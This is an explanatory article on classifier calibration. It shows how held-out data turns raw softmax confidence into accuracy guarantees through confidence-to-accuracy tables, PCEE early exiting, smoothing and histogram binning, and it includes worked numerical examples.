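# Turning a classifier's confidence into an accuracy guarantee with held-out data

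## Confidence, accuracy and calibration

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "healthy" or "diseased" for a chest X-ray. Most classifiers also give the label they choose a score between 0 and 1. For many classifiers, this score is not the probability that the label is correct, although people naturally read it that way. Among answers with a score of 0.9, the share that are right may be far from 90%. Anyone who wants to use only answers of a certain accuracy can instead use labelled examples that were not part of training to work out how accuracy relates to the score.

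### Where the score comes from

The score before any correction is the *raw confidence*. In a neural network it usually comes from the softmax function. The last layer computes one number per label, the *logit*, which can have any size and either sign. For K labels with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, softmax computes

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

The K outputs are positive and add up to 1. The network predicts the label with the largest output, and that output is the raw confidence. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 1.5 and 0.5. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6. Dividing each by their sum, 60.7, gives outputs of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The network therefore predicts "cat" with a raw confidence of 0.90.

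Softmax turns any three numbers into shares of 1, even the logits of a network with random weights, so its outputs need not match how often the network is right. An output of 0.90 corresponds to a 90% success rate only if training makes it so, and training only partly encourages this. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the output for the correct label, averaged over the training examples. With unlimited data, the true probabilities would minimise this loss. But on a finite training set, a large network that already labels nearly all its examples correctly can keep lowering the loss by pushing its confidence on them towards 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) offers this as an explanation for overconfidence but does not claim to have shown the cause. One of the paper's training runs used CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small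 photographs in 100 classes. During part of that run, the network's probabilities got worse even as it chose labels more accurately, with the loss on unseen images rising while the error on them fell from 29% to 27%.

The training labels add to the problem. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a standard label puts probability 1 on one class and 0 on all the others, even for an image over which human annotators would disagree. Training therefore never gives the network an intermediate target such as 0.7.

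### Calibration and how to measure it

*Calibration* is agreement between the stated confidence and the frequency of being right at that confidence. If Y is the true label, Ŷ the predicted one and P̂ the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a classifier is calibrated, we expect 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 to be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, and its outcome cannot show that 0.8 was the proper score for it.

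Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and assigns every input a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

The definition is hard to check directly on data because confidence is a continuous number, and hardly any two predictions share the same value. The standard solution is to divide the range of confidence into intervals, or *bins*, and pool the examples in each. The *bin accuracy* is the share of a bin's examples that the classifier labelled correctly. A *reliability diagram* plots bin accuracy against confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated, below it where the classifier is overconfident (its confidence is higher than its accuracy), and above it where it is underconfident.

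The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n predictions in M bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of them,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

Here acc is the bin accuracy and conf is the average confidence in the bin. An invented classifier with 200 test predictions shows the calculation:

| Raw confidence | Predictions | Correct | Bin accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
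|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 32 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 76 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.18 |

The first two bins each hold a quarter of the predictions and the last holds half, so the ECE is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.115. On average, confidence and accuracy differ by 11.5 percentage points.

The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap. This classifier is slightly underconfident in its lowest bin and badly overconfident in its highest, but its ECE would be the same if all three gaps had the same sign. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all 200 predictions go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.775 and the accuracy is 0.68. The gap is then only 0.095, because the underconfidence cancels out part of the overconfidence.

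For real networks the gap can be large. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, against 4.85% for a much older five-layer design. The standard lesson became that modern networks are overconfident, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes overconfidence as the usual direction. But in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that newer image models were underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older and less accurate vision transformer had an ECE of only 3.8%. With language models, the direction can depend on the questions. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the confidence that models reported tended to be too high on logical reasoning and on spotting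 fabricated content, and too low on easier sets of science and English questions. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score, say ten points, would therefore improve calibration for some classifiers and worsen it for others.

The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number T, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers every confidence without changing the predicted labels. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

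### Why the examples must be held out

All of these measurements need labelled examples from outside the training set, because a classifier can be much better calibrated on its training data than on new data. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) describes a vision transformer trained to tell cars from trucks on 10,000 synthetic images. Early in training, the ECE stayed below 0.05 on both the training images and unseen ones. Later, the training ECE went to zero, while the ECE on unseen images rose until it was close to the error rate.

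By the end of training, the network labels practically every training image correctly with a confidence near 1, so it is calibrated on those images. It also gives most new images a confidence near 1, but it gets some of them wrong. Someone who measured the accuracy of the highest-confidence bin on training images would get almost 100% and apply that figure to nearly every new prediction.

Each training example helped to shape the classifier, so its errors on the training set are not independent observations. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains, the law of large numbers therefore does not guarantee that their average is close to the true error rate. The average is usually too low. A *held-out set*, meaning labelled examples not used in training, avoids this problem because the classifier is fixed before it is tested on them. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the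 remaining task as simply estimating a mean. This is like tossing a bent coin many times to learn how often it lands heads.

The comparison with a coin holds only if the held-out examples are *independent draws from the same distribution* as the cases the classifier will be used on. Independence means that knowing one example doesn't help predict the next. A thousand frames from ten videos aren't independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they provide far less information about accuracy than a thousand unrelated photographs. "The same distribution" means that future cases come from the same source in the same mix. Accuracy on scans from one hospital's machine, for example, may be a poor guide to accuracy on scans from another's.

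*No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that if both assumptions hold, a test set can validate any model from any training procedure, with no assumptions about how the model works. Even the training data may come from somewhere else, since only the held-out set has to match the cases in use. However, the same paper points out that nothing can guarantee the sampling, which depends on how people collected the data.

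Guo and colleagues note that in practice engineers can calibrate a network on the same set they used to tune its settings. This saves data, which matters in fields such as medicine where labels are expensive, but the set is no longer strictly independent of the classifier it helped to choose. The harm is probably small if the engineers chose among only a handful of settings, though a strict guarantee requires fresh examples.

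### What people do with a threshold

A user can decide which predictions to rely on by setting a confidence threshold, accepting the predictions above it, and sending the rest to a person or to a larger, more expensive model. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that refers a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. The accepted predictions are called the *accepted set*, and their share of all predictions is the *coverage*. Raising the threshold normally makes the accepted set more accurate but lowers the coverage, so the doctor reviews more cases.

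The other use is to save computation inside a single network. Easy inputs often don't need all of a deep network's layers, so an *early-exit network* has additional small classifiers, called exits, at intermediate layers. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which is to stop at the first exit whose largest softmax output exceeds a threshold and return that exit's answer. If no exit exceeds the threshold, the input goes through to the last layer. A lower threshold saves more computation but loses some accuracy.

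In both cases the user wants a certain accuracy but has to set a confidence cut-off. The invented classifier above shows how little the user can infer about one from the other. A cut-off of 0.8 accepts the top bin, which holds half of all predictions, and 76% of those are correct, slightly less than the cut-off suggests. A cut-off of 0.6 accepts the upper two bins, where 108 of 150 predictions are correct, or 72%, which is well above 60%. Raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 improves accuracy by four percentage points but rejects a third of the predictions accepted before. The user could not have worked out any of this from the scores alone.

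Perfect calibration would only partly fix this. The accuracy of the accepted set would then equal its *average* confidence, which is higher than the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, that average would be 94% for the confidences in the table, but barely more than 80% if the confidences were bunched just above 0.8. The cut-off would therefore set only a minimum accuracy, and a user who chose 0.8 to get 80% accuracy on average might send far too many cases to the doctor.

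*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem in early-exit networks with a photograph of a snake. A vision transformer with an exit at every layer and a confidence cut-off of 0.75 stops at the fifth layer with the wrong label. This example proves little, since even a perfectly calibrated exit gets a quarter of the inputs wrong at a confidence of 0.75, and the paper's appendix reports that early layers on the same pretrained backbone were underconfident overall. The results on whole test sets are better evidence. They come from applying confidence cut-offs to MSDNet, an image network designed for early exits. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a cut-off of 0.75 gave an overall accuracy of 91.69%. On CIFAR-100, the same design with a cut-off of 0.73 gave 72.72%. Nearly identical cut-offs gave accuracies 19 points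 apart, one far above its cut-off and the other just below it. Much of that difference comes from the difficulty of the two tasks, which the cut-off does not measure.

Mofakhami and colleagues proposed a solution, Performance Control Early Exiting (PCEE), in December 2024. It puts the threshold on accuracy instead of on the score. The user chooses an *accuracy target*, t, and the network accepts a prediction only if its predictions on held-out examples with similar raw confidence were right at least that often. In the invented example, a target of 70% means that the network accepts only predictions in the top bin, where accuracy is 76%. With a target of 80%, it accepts none, however close to 1 the scores are. The method leaves the classifier unchanged, and the confidence no longer has to be a probability because it is used only to find comparable examples. Mofakhami and colleagues describe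 the method as ensuring a lower bound on accuracy, but the 76% is an estimate from 100 examples, and another 100 from the same source might have given 70% or 82%.

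## Building the confidence-to-accuracy table and applying an accuracy threshold

Mofakhami and colleagues designed PCEE for networks with several exits, but the procedure is easier to follow for an ordinary classifier with a single output. An engineer makes a table of accuracies once, before deployment, and each new prediction then needs only a lookup.

### Making the table

The engineer runs the finished classifier on every held-out example and records the raw confidence c and an outcome y, which is 1 if the predicted label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The later steps use only these two numbers, so even a classifier with a thousand classes has only two possible outcomes per example. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, reduce top-label calibration to a yes-or-no problem in the same way.

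The engineer then divides the range of confidence into bins. If bin m holds $n_m$ examples and the classifier labelled $k_m$ of them correctly, the bin accuracy is

$$a_m = \frac{k_m}{n_m}.$$

The *confidence-to-accuracy table* lists the bins with their accuracies. A reliability diagram plots the same numbers. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) treats such a diagram as a regression, in which binning approximates the unknown curve of the probability of being right at each confidence, using a constant value for each bin. The paper traces the practice to meteorologists, who were making such tables for their forecasts by 1920.

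Here is an invented table for a classifier with 1,000 held-out predictions:

| Raw confidence | Held-out predictions | Correct | Bin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 52 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 150 | 93 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 142 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 250 | 205 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 300 | 282 | 0.94 |

The classifier is right on 774 of the 1,000, so accepting everything would give an accuracy of 77.4%.

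These bins have equal width. The common alternative is to sort the examples by confidence and split them into groups of equal size. Each bin's accuracy estimate then uses the same number of examples, but a bin has to cover a wide range of confidence where examples are scarce. Equal-width bins all cover the same amount of the confidence range, but some may contain hardly any examples.

### Looking up a new prediction

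If the classifier labels a new image with a confidence of 0.87, the prediction falls in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the accuracy was 0.82. The program accepts the label if t = 0.80 but rejects it if t = 0.85. In general, it accepts a prediction if $a_m \ge t$, where m is the bin that contains the prediction's confidence. Confidence is used only to select a row of the table, so another score that tends to separate right answers from wrong ones can replace it. Mofakhami and colleagues mention the entropy of the softmax outputs, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the labels.

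At t = 0.80 the top two bins pass. They hold 550 of the 1,000 predictions, and 487 of those are correct, so the accepted set has an accuracy of 88.5% at a coverage of 55%. A user who changes the target doesn't have to retrain the classifier or rebuild the table, because t appears only in the final comparison:

| Target t | Bins accepted | Predictions accepted | Correct | Accuracy of accepted set |
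|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6 and above | 900 | 722 | 80.2% |
| 0.70 | 0.7 and above | 750 | 629 | 83.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.8 and above | 550 | 487 | 88.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.9 and above | 300 | 282 | 94.0% |
| 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Bin accuracy rises steadily with confidence here, so the table converts each accuracy target into a single confidence cut-off. In real tables, the rise is often less steady. If the accuracy of a middle bin falls below the target t, the program rejects predictions in that bin while accepting some with lower confidence.

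The accuracy of a bin with no held-out examples is undefined, since $k_m/n_m$ is zero divided by zero. An empty bin is harmless if it lies entirely below 1/K, because the largest of K softmax outputs is never smaller than that. With ten classes, for example, the confidence is never under 0.1. But a new prediction can land in any other empty bin, and the algorithm published by Mofakhami and colleagues has no step for that case, so the programmer has to decide how to handle it.

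If a bin is empty, the cautious choice is to reject predictions that fall in it, because there is no evidence that the bin meets the target. This reduces coverage only slightly. If 0.3% of all predictions belonged in the bin, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none of them. The programmer could also merge the bin with a neighbour, assuming that accuracy is similar there. A program that sets every bin accuracy to 0 before counting will reject these predictions by default.

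Nearly empty bins are more dangerous. A bin whose only example was classified correctly has a measured accuracy of 100% and meets every target. If a bin has three examples and a true accuracy of 60%, the classifier gets all three right about 22% of the time. Requiring a minimum count per bin, say 30, removes the worst cases, but even 250 examples give only an estimate of a bin's true accuracy.

### What the target is a lower bound on

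The lower bound on accuracy that Mofakhami and colleagues describe could mean either of two things:

- **A floor for every bin:** the classifier is right at least a share t of the time in each accepted bin.
- **A floor for the average:** it is right at least a share t of the time over the accepted set as a whole.

The lookup rule imposes a floor for every bin. If the bin accuracies are exact, meaning that they equal the classifier's accuracy on new predictions in those bins, the floor for the average follows. Let $w_m$ be the share of accepted predictions that fall in bin m, so that the shares add up to 1. The accuracy of the accepted set is then

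$$A = \sum_{m\ \text{accepted}} w_m a_m \;\ge\; \sum_{m\ \text{accepted}} w_m t = t,$$

because every accepted bin has $a_m \ge t$. The proof uses nothing about the shares except that they are non-negative and add up to 1. New cases can therefore fall into the bins in quite different proportions from the held-out ones, and A stays at or above t as long as accuracy within each bin stays the same. In the example it cannot drop below 82%, the accuracy of the weaker accepted bin.

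A group of bins can meet an accuracy floor on average even when one of them falls below it. The top four bins together have an accuracy of 80.2%, which meets an average floor of 80%, but predictions in one of them are right only 62% of the time.

The average usually lands well above t, because the rule rejects every bin below the target and leaves nothing to offset the bins above it. Subtracting t from both sides gives the surplus exactly:

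$$A - t = \sum_{m\ \text{accepted}} w_m (a_m - t).$$

For t = 0.80 this is (250 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.14) / 550, or 8.5 percentage points, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the top bin. The surplus disappears only if every accepted bin has an accuracy of exactly t. It is large when a classifier is often very confident and usually right. On CIFAR-10, for example, the large MSDNet with PCEE reached an overall accuracy of 92.31% at a target of 75% and 93.75% at a target of 93%. Raising the target by 18 points moved the accuracy by less than one and a half. (Those figures also include images that no intermediate exit accepted.)

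Someone who only needs an average accuracy of 80% gives up a lot of coverage by using the bin-by-bin rule with t = 0.80. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) derives the best rule for each aim, assuming that the probability of error is known for every input.

One aim is to minimise the total loss from errors and rejections, a formulation that goes back to C. K. Chow in 1970. If an accepted error adds a loss of 1 and a rejection adds ε, the best rule accepts an input when its probability of error is below ε. Setting ε = 1 − t gives the lookup rule, which uses the bin's error rate in place of the input's own error probability. A target of 80% then suits a clinic in which one wrong label does as much harm as five unnecessary referrals to a doctor. In the example, accepting the top two bins gives 63 errors and 450 rejections, for a total loss of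 63 + 450 × 0.2 = 153. Accepting only the top bin gives a loss of 158, and accepting the top three gives 171.

The other aim is to accept as many predictions as possible while keeping the average error rate at or below a limit λ. The best rule again starts with the safest predictions, but Franc and colleagues prove that its cut-off on individual error is λ + b, where b is zero or more. The rule can therefore accept predictions with an individual error above λ, as long as safer ones offset them. With λ = 0.20, the top two bins have 487 correct answers, 47 more than the 440 needed for 80% accuracy. The next two bins fall 18 and 27 short of 80%, so the rule can accept both and still have two correct answers to spare. The whole lowest bin falls 28 short, so the rule can accept only one fourteenth of it, or about seven predictions picked at random. Accepting these additional predictions raises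 coverage from 55% to almost 91%.

In *Improving the accuracy of automated labeling of specimen images datasets* (2024), Bateux, Koss and other botanists at Yale trained networks to tell whether pressed plants were budding, flowering or fruiting. For each confidence cut-off, they measured the average accuracy of the validation predictions above it and the share of predictions it rejected. The flowering classifier was 86.3% accurate with nothing rejected. A cut-off of 0.75 raised accuracy to 91.8% and rejected 19% of predictions, while a cut-off of 0.90 raised it to 95.1% and rejected 37%.

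Those numbers imply that only roughly 80% of the predictions with a confidence between 0.75 and 0.90 were correct. These predictions make up 18% of the total. A botanist who wants an average accuracy of 90% can keep them all, but one who requires at least 90% in every bin would have to exclude them.

The average is the sensible choice for the botanists, because the statistic they wanted depends mainly on how many labels are wrong. They used the labels to repeat a study of fruiting dates, in which hand-made labels had shown invasive species fruiting 26 days later than native ones. The automatic labels gave a difference of 25 days with a cut-off near 0.99, and 9 days without any rejection. For decisions about single cases, the floor for every bin is closer to what people want, because a patient whose scan falls in a bin with 62% accuracy doesn't benefit from the accuracy of other people's scans.

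Even that floor covers only the average accuracy within a bin. Suppose that in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the lower half holds 125 predictions with 97 correct and the upper half holds 125 with 108 correct. The whole bin meets an 80% target at 82%, but the lower half is only 77.6% accurate. Splitting the bin in half would reveal the difference, but leave half as many examples for each estimate. Kumar and colleagues found that this kind of averaging hides much of the calibration error in real networks. On ImageNet, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins for a network they had already recalibrated, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

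### Smoothing the table

Mofakhami and colleagues used 50 bins, which are each 0.02 wide if they divide the range from 0 to 1 equally. For the CIFAR experiments they held out 10% of the training images, or 5,000. That is 100 per bin on average, but they noticed that some bins contained very few examples and gave inaccurate figures. Their variant *PCEE-WS* smooths the outcomes before binning. For each held-out example j, it finds the H held-out examples with the closest confidence, a set written $N_H(j)$, and replaces the outcome $y_j$ with their average:

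$$s_j = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i \in N_H(j)} y_i.$$

The bin accuracy is then the average of the $s_j$ in the bin instead of the average of the $y_j$. The lookup and the comparison with $t$ stay the same. In the experiments, $H$ was 150. If the classifier mislabelled an example with a confidence of 0.63 but got 93 of the 150 nearest examples right, $s_j = 0.62$ replaces $y_j = 0$ for that example.

Smoothing makes the accuracy estimate for a bin with few examples depend much less on luck. Suppose a bin has four examples and a true accuracy of 75%. Its raw accuracy has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and 32% of the time all four examples are correct, so the bin meets any accuracy target. An average over 150 outcomes with the same true accuracy has a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. Averaging the four smoothed values barely reduces this further, because the examples are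 so close together that they share almost all their neighbours. Smoothing hardly changes the result in a bin with thousands of examples, because most of the neighbours are already in the bin.

Kumar and colleagues use the same effect differently. They fit a smooth curve to the outcomes, then average the curve's values in each bin. These values vary much less than the raw outcomes, which are zeros and ones, so their average is less noisy. With 100 bins, the calibration error was 35% lower on CIFAR-10 and five times lower on ImageNet than with averages of raw outcomes. This supports smoothing before binning in general, but it is little evidence on whether 150 neighbours is a good number.

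Smoothing also introduces *bias*, an error that remains whichever examples are sampled, because the neighbours may come from parts of the range where the classifier is more or less accurate. Suppose accuracy jumps from 70% to 90% at a confidence of 0.9, and each bin nearby holds 30 evenly spaced examples. For an example in the bin just below the jump, about 60 of the 150 neighbours lie above the jump on average. The bin's smoothed accuracy is therefore about 78%, so it passes a target of 75% even though its true accuracy is 70%. The bin just above the jump has a smoothed accuracy of about 82%, so it fails a target of 85% that it should pass. The bias is small where accuracy rises in a straight line, because the neighbours on either side balance out.

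The neighbours span a wider range of confidence where examples are sparse. Liao's lecture slides *Kernel smoothing methods in the book "The elements of statistical learning"* (2019) explain, following the textbook, that averaging over more observations lowers the variance but raises the bias. With a fixed number of neighbours, the variance stays constant and the bias grows where observations are sparse. With a window of fixed width, the bias stays constant and the variance grows there instead. For instance, one smoothed calibration measure in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses a bell-shaped weighting with a width of 0.01 everywhere, so it averages over few examples in the sparse parts of the range. PCEE-WS has more bias in those parts, which are also where smoothing is most needed.

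In the five-bin example, the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 has only 100 examples, so smoothing with H = 150 includes at least 50 neighbours from the next bin, where accuracy is 62%. There are no examples below 0.5 to balance them. If confidences are evenly spread and accuracy is constant within each bin, smoothing raises the lowest bin's estimated accuracy from 52% to about 56%. With a target of 55%, the program would accept predictions that are right 52% of the time.

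At the top of the range, the neighbours all have lower confidence. If accuracy is still rising there, the smoothed figure is too low, which reduces coverage somewhat but doesn't put the accuracy floor at risk. The effect should be small for networks whose confidences cluster near 1, since 150 neighbours then span a very narrow interval. However, many of those confidences may round to exactly 1, which makes "the 150 nearest" ambiguous. The usual remedy, given by Liao, is to average the outcomes of all tied examples and give that average a correspondingly larger weight.

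Where accuracy changes steadily, fitting a straight line to the neighbours instead of averaging them removes most of the bias at the ends. Błasiok and Nakkiran reduce the bias by using weights that fall off with distance and folding the part that would extend below 0 or above 1 back into the range. PCEE-WS uses neither method.

In the published experiments, smoothing made little difference. With the large MSDNet on CIFAR-10, PCEE-WS was 0.15 points more accurate than plain PCEE at a target of 75% and 0.02 points more accurate at 93%. With the small network at 75%, it was 0.06 points less accurate. On ImageNet, where the held-out 4% of the training set is roughly 50,000 images, the two versions differed by at most 0.03 points. For comparison, the accuracy of PCEE-WS on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points across training runs.

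## Comparison with histogram binning

The confidence-to-accuracy table is much older than PCEE. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) used nearly the same table in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* to correct a classifier's scores. Their method is now called *histogram binning*, or sometimes uniform-mass binning.

### The algorithm and its equivalence to PCEE

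Zadrozny and Elkan wanted to help a charity decide which past donors to write to. Each letter cost $0.68, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a donation times its expected size exceeded that. The cut-off is a probability of 6.8% for an expected donation of $10, and 3.4% for one of $20. The charity therefore needed actual probabilities, not just a ranking of donors. Their naive Bayes classifier gave scores far too close to 0 or 1, because it treats a person's attributes as independent within each class and so counts overlapping evidence several times.

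The correction has four steps:

1. Sort the labelled examples by score.
2. Cut the sorted list into B groups of equal size, and note the range of scores in each.
3. In each group, compute the share of examples that belong to the class of interest.
4. Give each new example the share of the group whose range contains its score.

Zadrozny and Elkan divided 95,412 records into ten groups of about 9,500 each. They filled the groups with the training data, which they considered safe for naive Bayes, but advised setting aside separate data for most other learning methods.

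To apply this to the predicted label of a classifier with many classes, replace "belongs to the class of interest" with "the classifier labelled it correctly". Step 3 then produces the bin accuracies $a_m$. If m(c) is the bin that contains the raw confidence c, histogram binning replaces c with

$$h(c) = a_{m(c)}.$$

A user who puts a threshold on this corrected confidence accepts a prediction if $h(c) \ge t$. PCEE without smoothing accepts it if $a_{m(c)} \ge t$, which is the same inequality. With the same bins and held-out examples, the two methods therefore accept the same predictions. In the five-bin example, histogram binning would change a confidence of 0.87 to 0.82 before comparing it with $t$.

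The equivalence holds only if histogram binning corrects the confidence of the predicted label alone. Some versions correct the score of every class separately, as Kumar and colleagues did in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The class with the highest corrected score may then differ from the original prediction.

Histogram binning produces a probability that can be used in any later calculation, such as the charity's, where the cut-off changes from person to person. PCEE uses that probability only to decide whether to stop. PCEE-WS also smooths the outcomes, which can change a bin's accuracy enough to reverse a decision. An early-exit network needs a separate histogram-binning table for each exit, because the same confidence can correspond to different accuracies at different depths.

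Mofakhami and colleagues did not compare PCEE with histogram binning or isotonic calibration. Their baselines were thresholds on raw confidence, temperature-scaled confidence and confidence from a Laplace approximation, which averages over plausible weights for each exit. They also tested an oracle that stops at the first exit whose label matches the last layer's. Histogram binning with the same bins would have given the same results as plain PCEE, so the experiments in effect compare histogram binning with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling did slightly worse than plain PCEE on CIFAR-100.

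Gupta and Ramdas (2021) reported results consistent with this in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, which compared histogram binning with temperature scaling on four network architectures. On CIFAR-10, histogram binning usually left a smaller calibration error, although temperature scaling did better on the ordinary ECE for one of the four, ResNet-50. Their version of histogram binning keeps a separate table for each predicted class, so it is finer than PCEE's.

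Mofakhami and colleagues recommend temperature scaling before PCEE if time permits. In their CIFAR-100 results, adding it to PCEE-WS changed accuracy by at most 0.14 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs. One reason to expect a small effect is that, with two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing that difference by the temperature T leaves the examples in the same order. Equal-count bins would contain the same examples, so no decision would change. With more classes, the order can shift somewhat, and with equal-width bins, examples can also cross a fixed bin edge.

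### Equal-width or equal-count bins

Zadrozny and Elkan's bins hold equal numbers of examples, but many later users divide the confidence range into bins of equal width. Equal-width edges can be set without data, but the bins fill very unevenly when a network is confident. When Gupta and Ramdas sorted a ResNet-50's CIFAR-10 test predictions into ten equal-width bins, nearly 92% fell in the top bin. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes the same imbalance for networks that label individual pixels, and uses equal-count bins for that reason.

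Suppose 5,000 held-out examples had the ResNet's confidence distribution. With 50 equal-width bins, the five bins above 0.9 would contain 4,600 examples, and the 40 bins between 0.1 and 0.9 would contain the other 400, about ten each. With 50 equal-count bins, 46 would lie above 0.9 and only four below. Each of those four would give a fairly steady estimate from its 100 examples, but that estimate would average over a wide range of confidence.

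Whether equal-count or equal-width bins are better for setting an accuracy threshold depends on the confidence at which accuracy crosses the target. If it crosses at 0.97, equal-count bins can locate the crossing much more precisely. If it crosses at 0.6, equal-width bins are narrower, but with ten examples each, their accuracy estimates are mostly noise. Mofakhami and colleagues don't specify which kind they used, but they added smoothing because some bins were nearly empty, which suggests equal widths.

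*Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, a second paper by the same pair (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021), tested both kinds of bins on records of 30,000 credit-card clients, some of whom had defaulted. Equal-width bins did well when judged on a typical prediction, but failed when every bin had to be accurate at once. Their errors were small in crowded bins and large in sparse ones. PCEE relies on the accuracy of each bin separately, so the second test is the relevant one.

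The choice of bins also affects measurements of calibration. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-count bins generally give a less biased estimate of the calibration error. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), language models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 while answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The ECE of the same answers differed by as much as 0.037 between the two kinds of bin, because the models repeatedly gave the same few numbers. With a scale from 0 to 20, the difference was typically below 0.01. Repeated values also make equal-count bins harder to form, since no edge can separate examples with identical confidence. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties.

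There is also a theoretical argument for equal-count bins. A *proper loss* is a penalty that a forecaster minimises by reporting the true probability. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that, for every proper loss, histogram binning with enough equal-count bins improves the classifier's predictions by at least as much as the best correction from a broad class of roughly order-preserving ones. This result is directly relevant to accuracy thresholds because Chow's loss, which is 1 for an accepted error and 1 − t for a rejection, is proper if the program accepts whenever the reported probability is at least t.

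### How many bins

Valdenegro-Toro advises choosing the number of bins by eye, checking that they hold similar numbers of examples and that none is empty. A single bin gives a very steady estimate, but every prediction gets the same accuracy. With one bin per example, every entry in the table is 0 or 1. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that such a table is perfectly calibrated on the held-out set but poor on new data. It recommends choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which means testing each candidate number on examples left out when filling the table.

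Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, put both effects into one quantity. Their *recalibration risk* is the average squared difference between the number in the table and the true accuracy at a prediction's exact confidence. It is the sum of two parts:

- **Calibration risk** comes from errors in the estimated bin accuracies. With n examples in B equal-count bins, each estimate averages n/B outcomes, so its squared error is on the order of B/n.
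- **Sharpness risk** comes from differences in accuracy within a bin. Each bin covers a share 1/B of all predictions. If accuracy changes by at most K times the share of predictions covered, it varies by at most K/B within the bin, and the squared difference is on the order of 1/B².

Up to constants and logarithms, the bound on the total risk is therefore

$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{1}{B^2}.$$

The B/n term rises with B and the 1/B² term falls. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives $1/n = 2/B^3$, so the best B grows in proportion to the cube root of n. The cube root is about 17 for 5,000 examples and 37 for 51,000. The proof assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and the 1/B² term also requires the limit K on how fast accuracy rises. Without that limit, the bound on the sharpness risk shrinks only as 1/B.

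The cube root gives the rate of growth but not the exact number. The best B also grows with $K^{2/3}$, so a curve that is eight times as steep needs four times as many bins. An invented case shows the scale. Suppose that accuracy rises in a straight line from 50% for the least confident prediction to 100% for the most confident. The risk is then close to B/(6n) + 1/(48B²), and its square root gives the typical error of the table in percentage points:

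| Number of bins | Typical error, 5,000 examples | Typical error, 51,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

The best number of bins here is 11 for the CIFAR sets and 23 for the ImageNet set. Using PCEE's 50 bins would raise the typical error on the ImageNet set only from 1.1 to 1.3 points, but would nearly double it on the CIFAR sets. A real network whose accuracy drops steeply among its least confident predictions would justify more bins than this straight line does.

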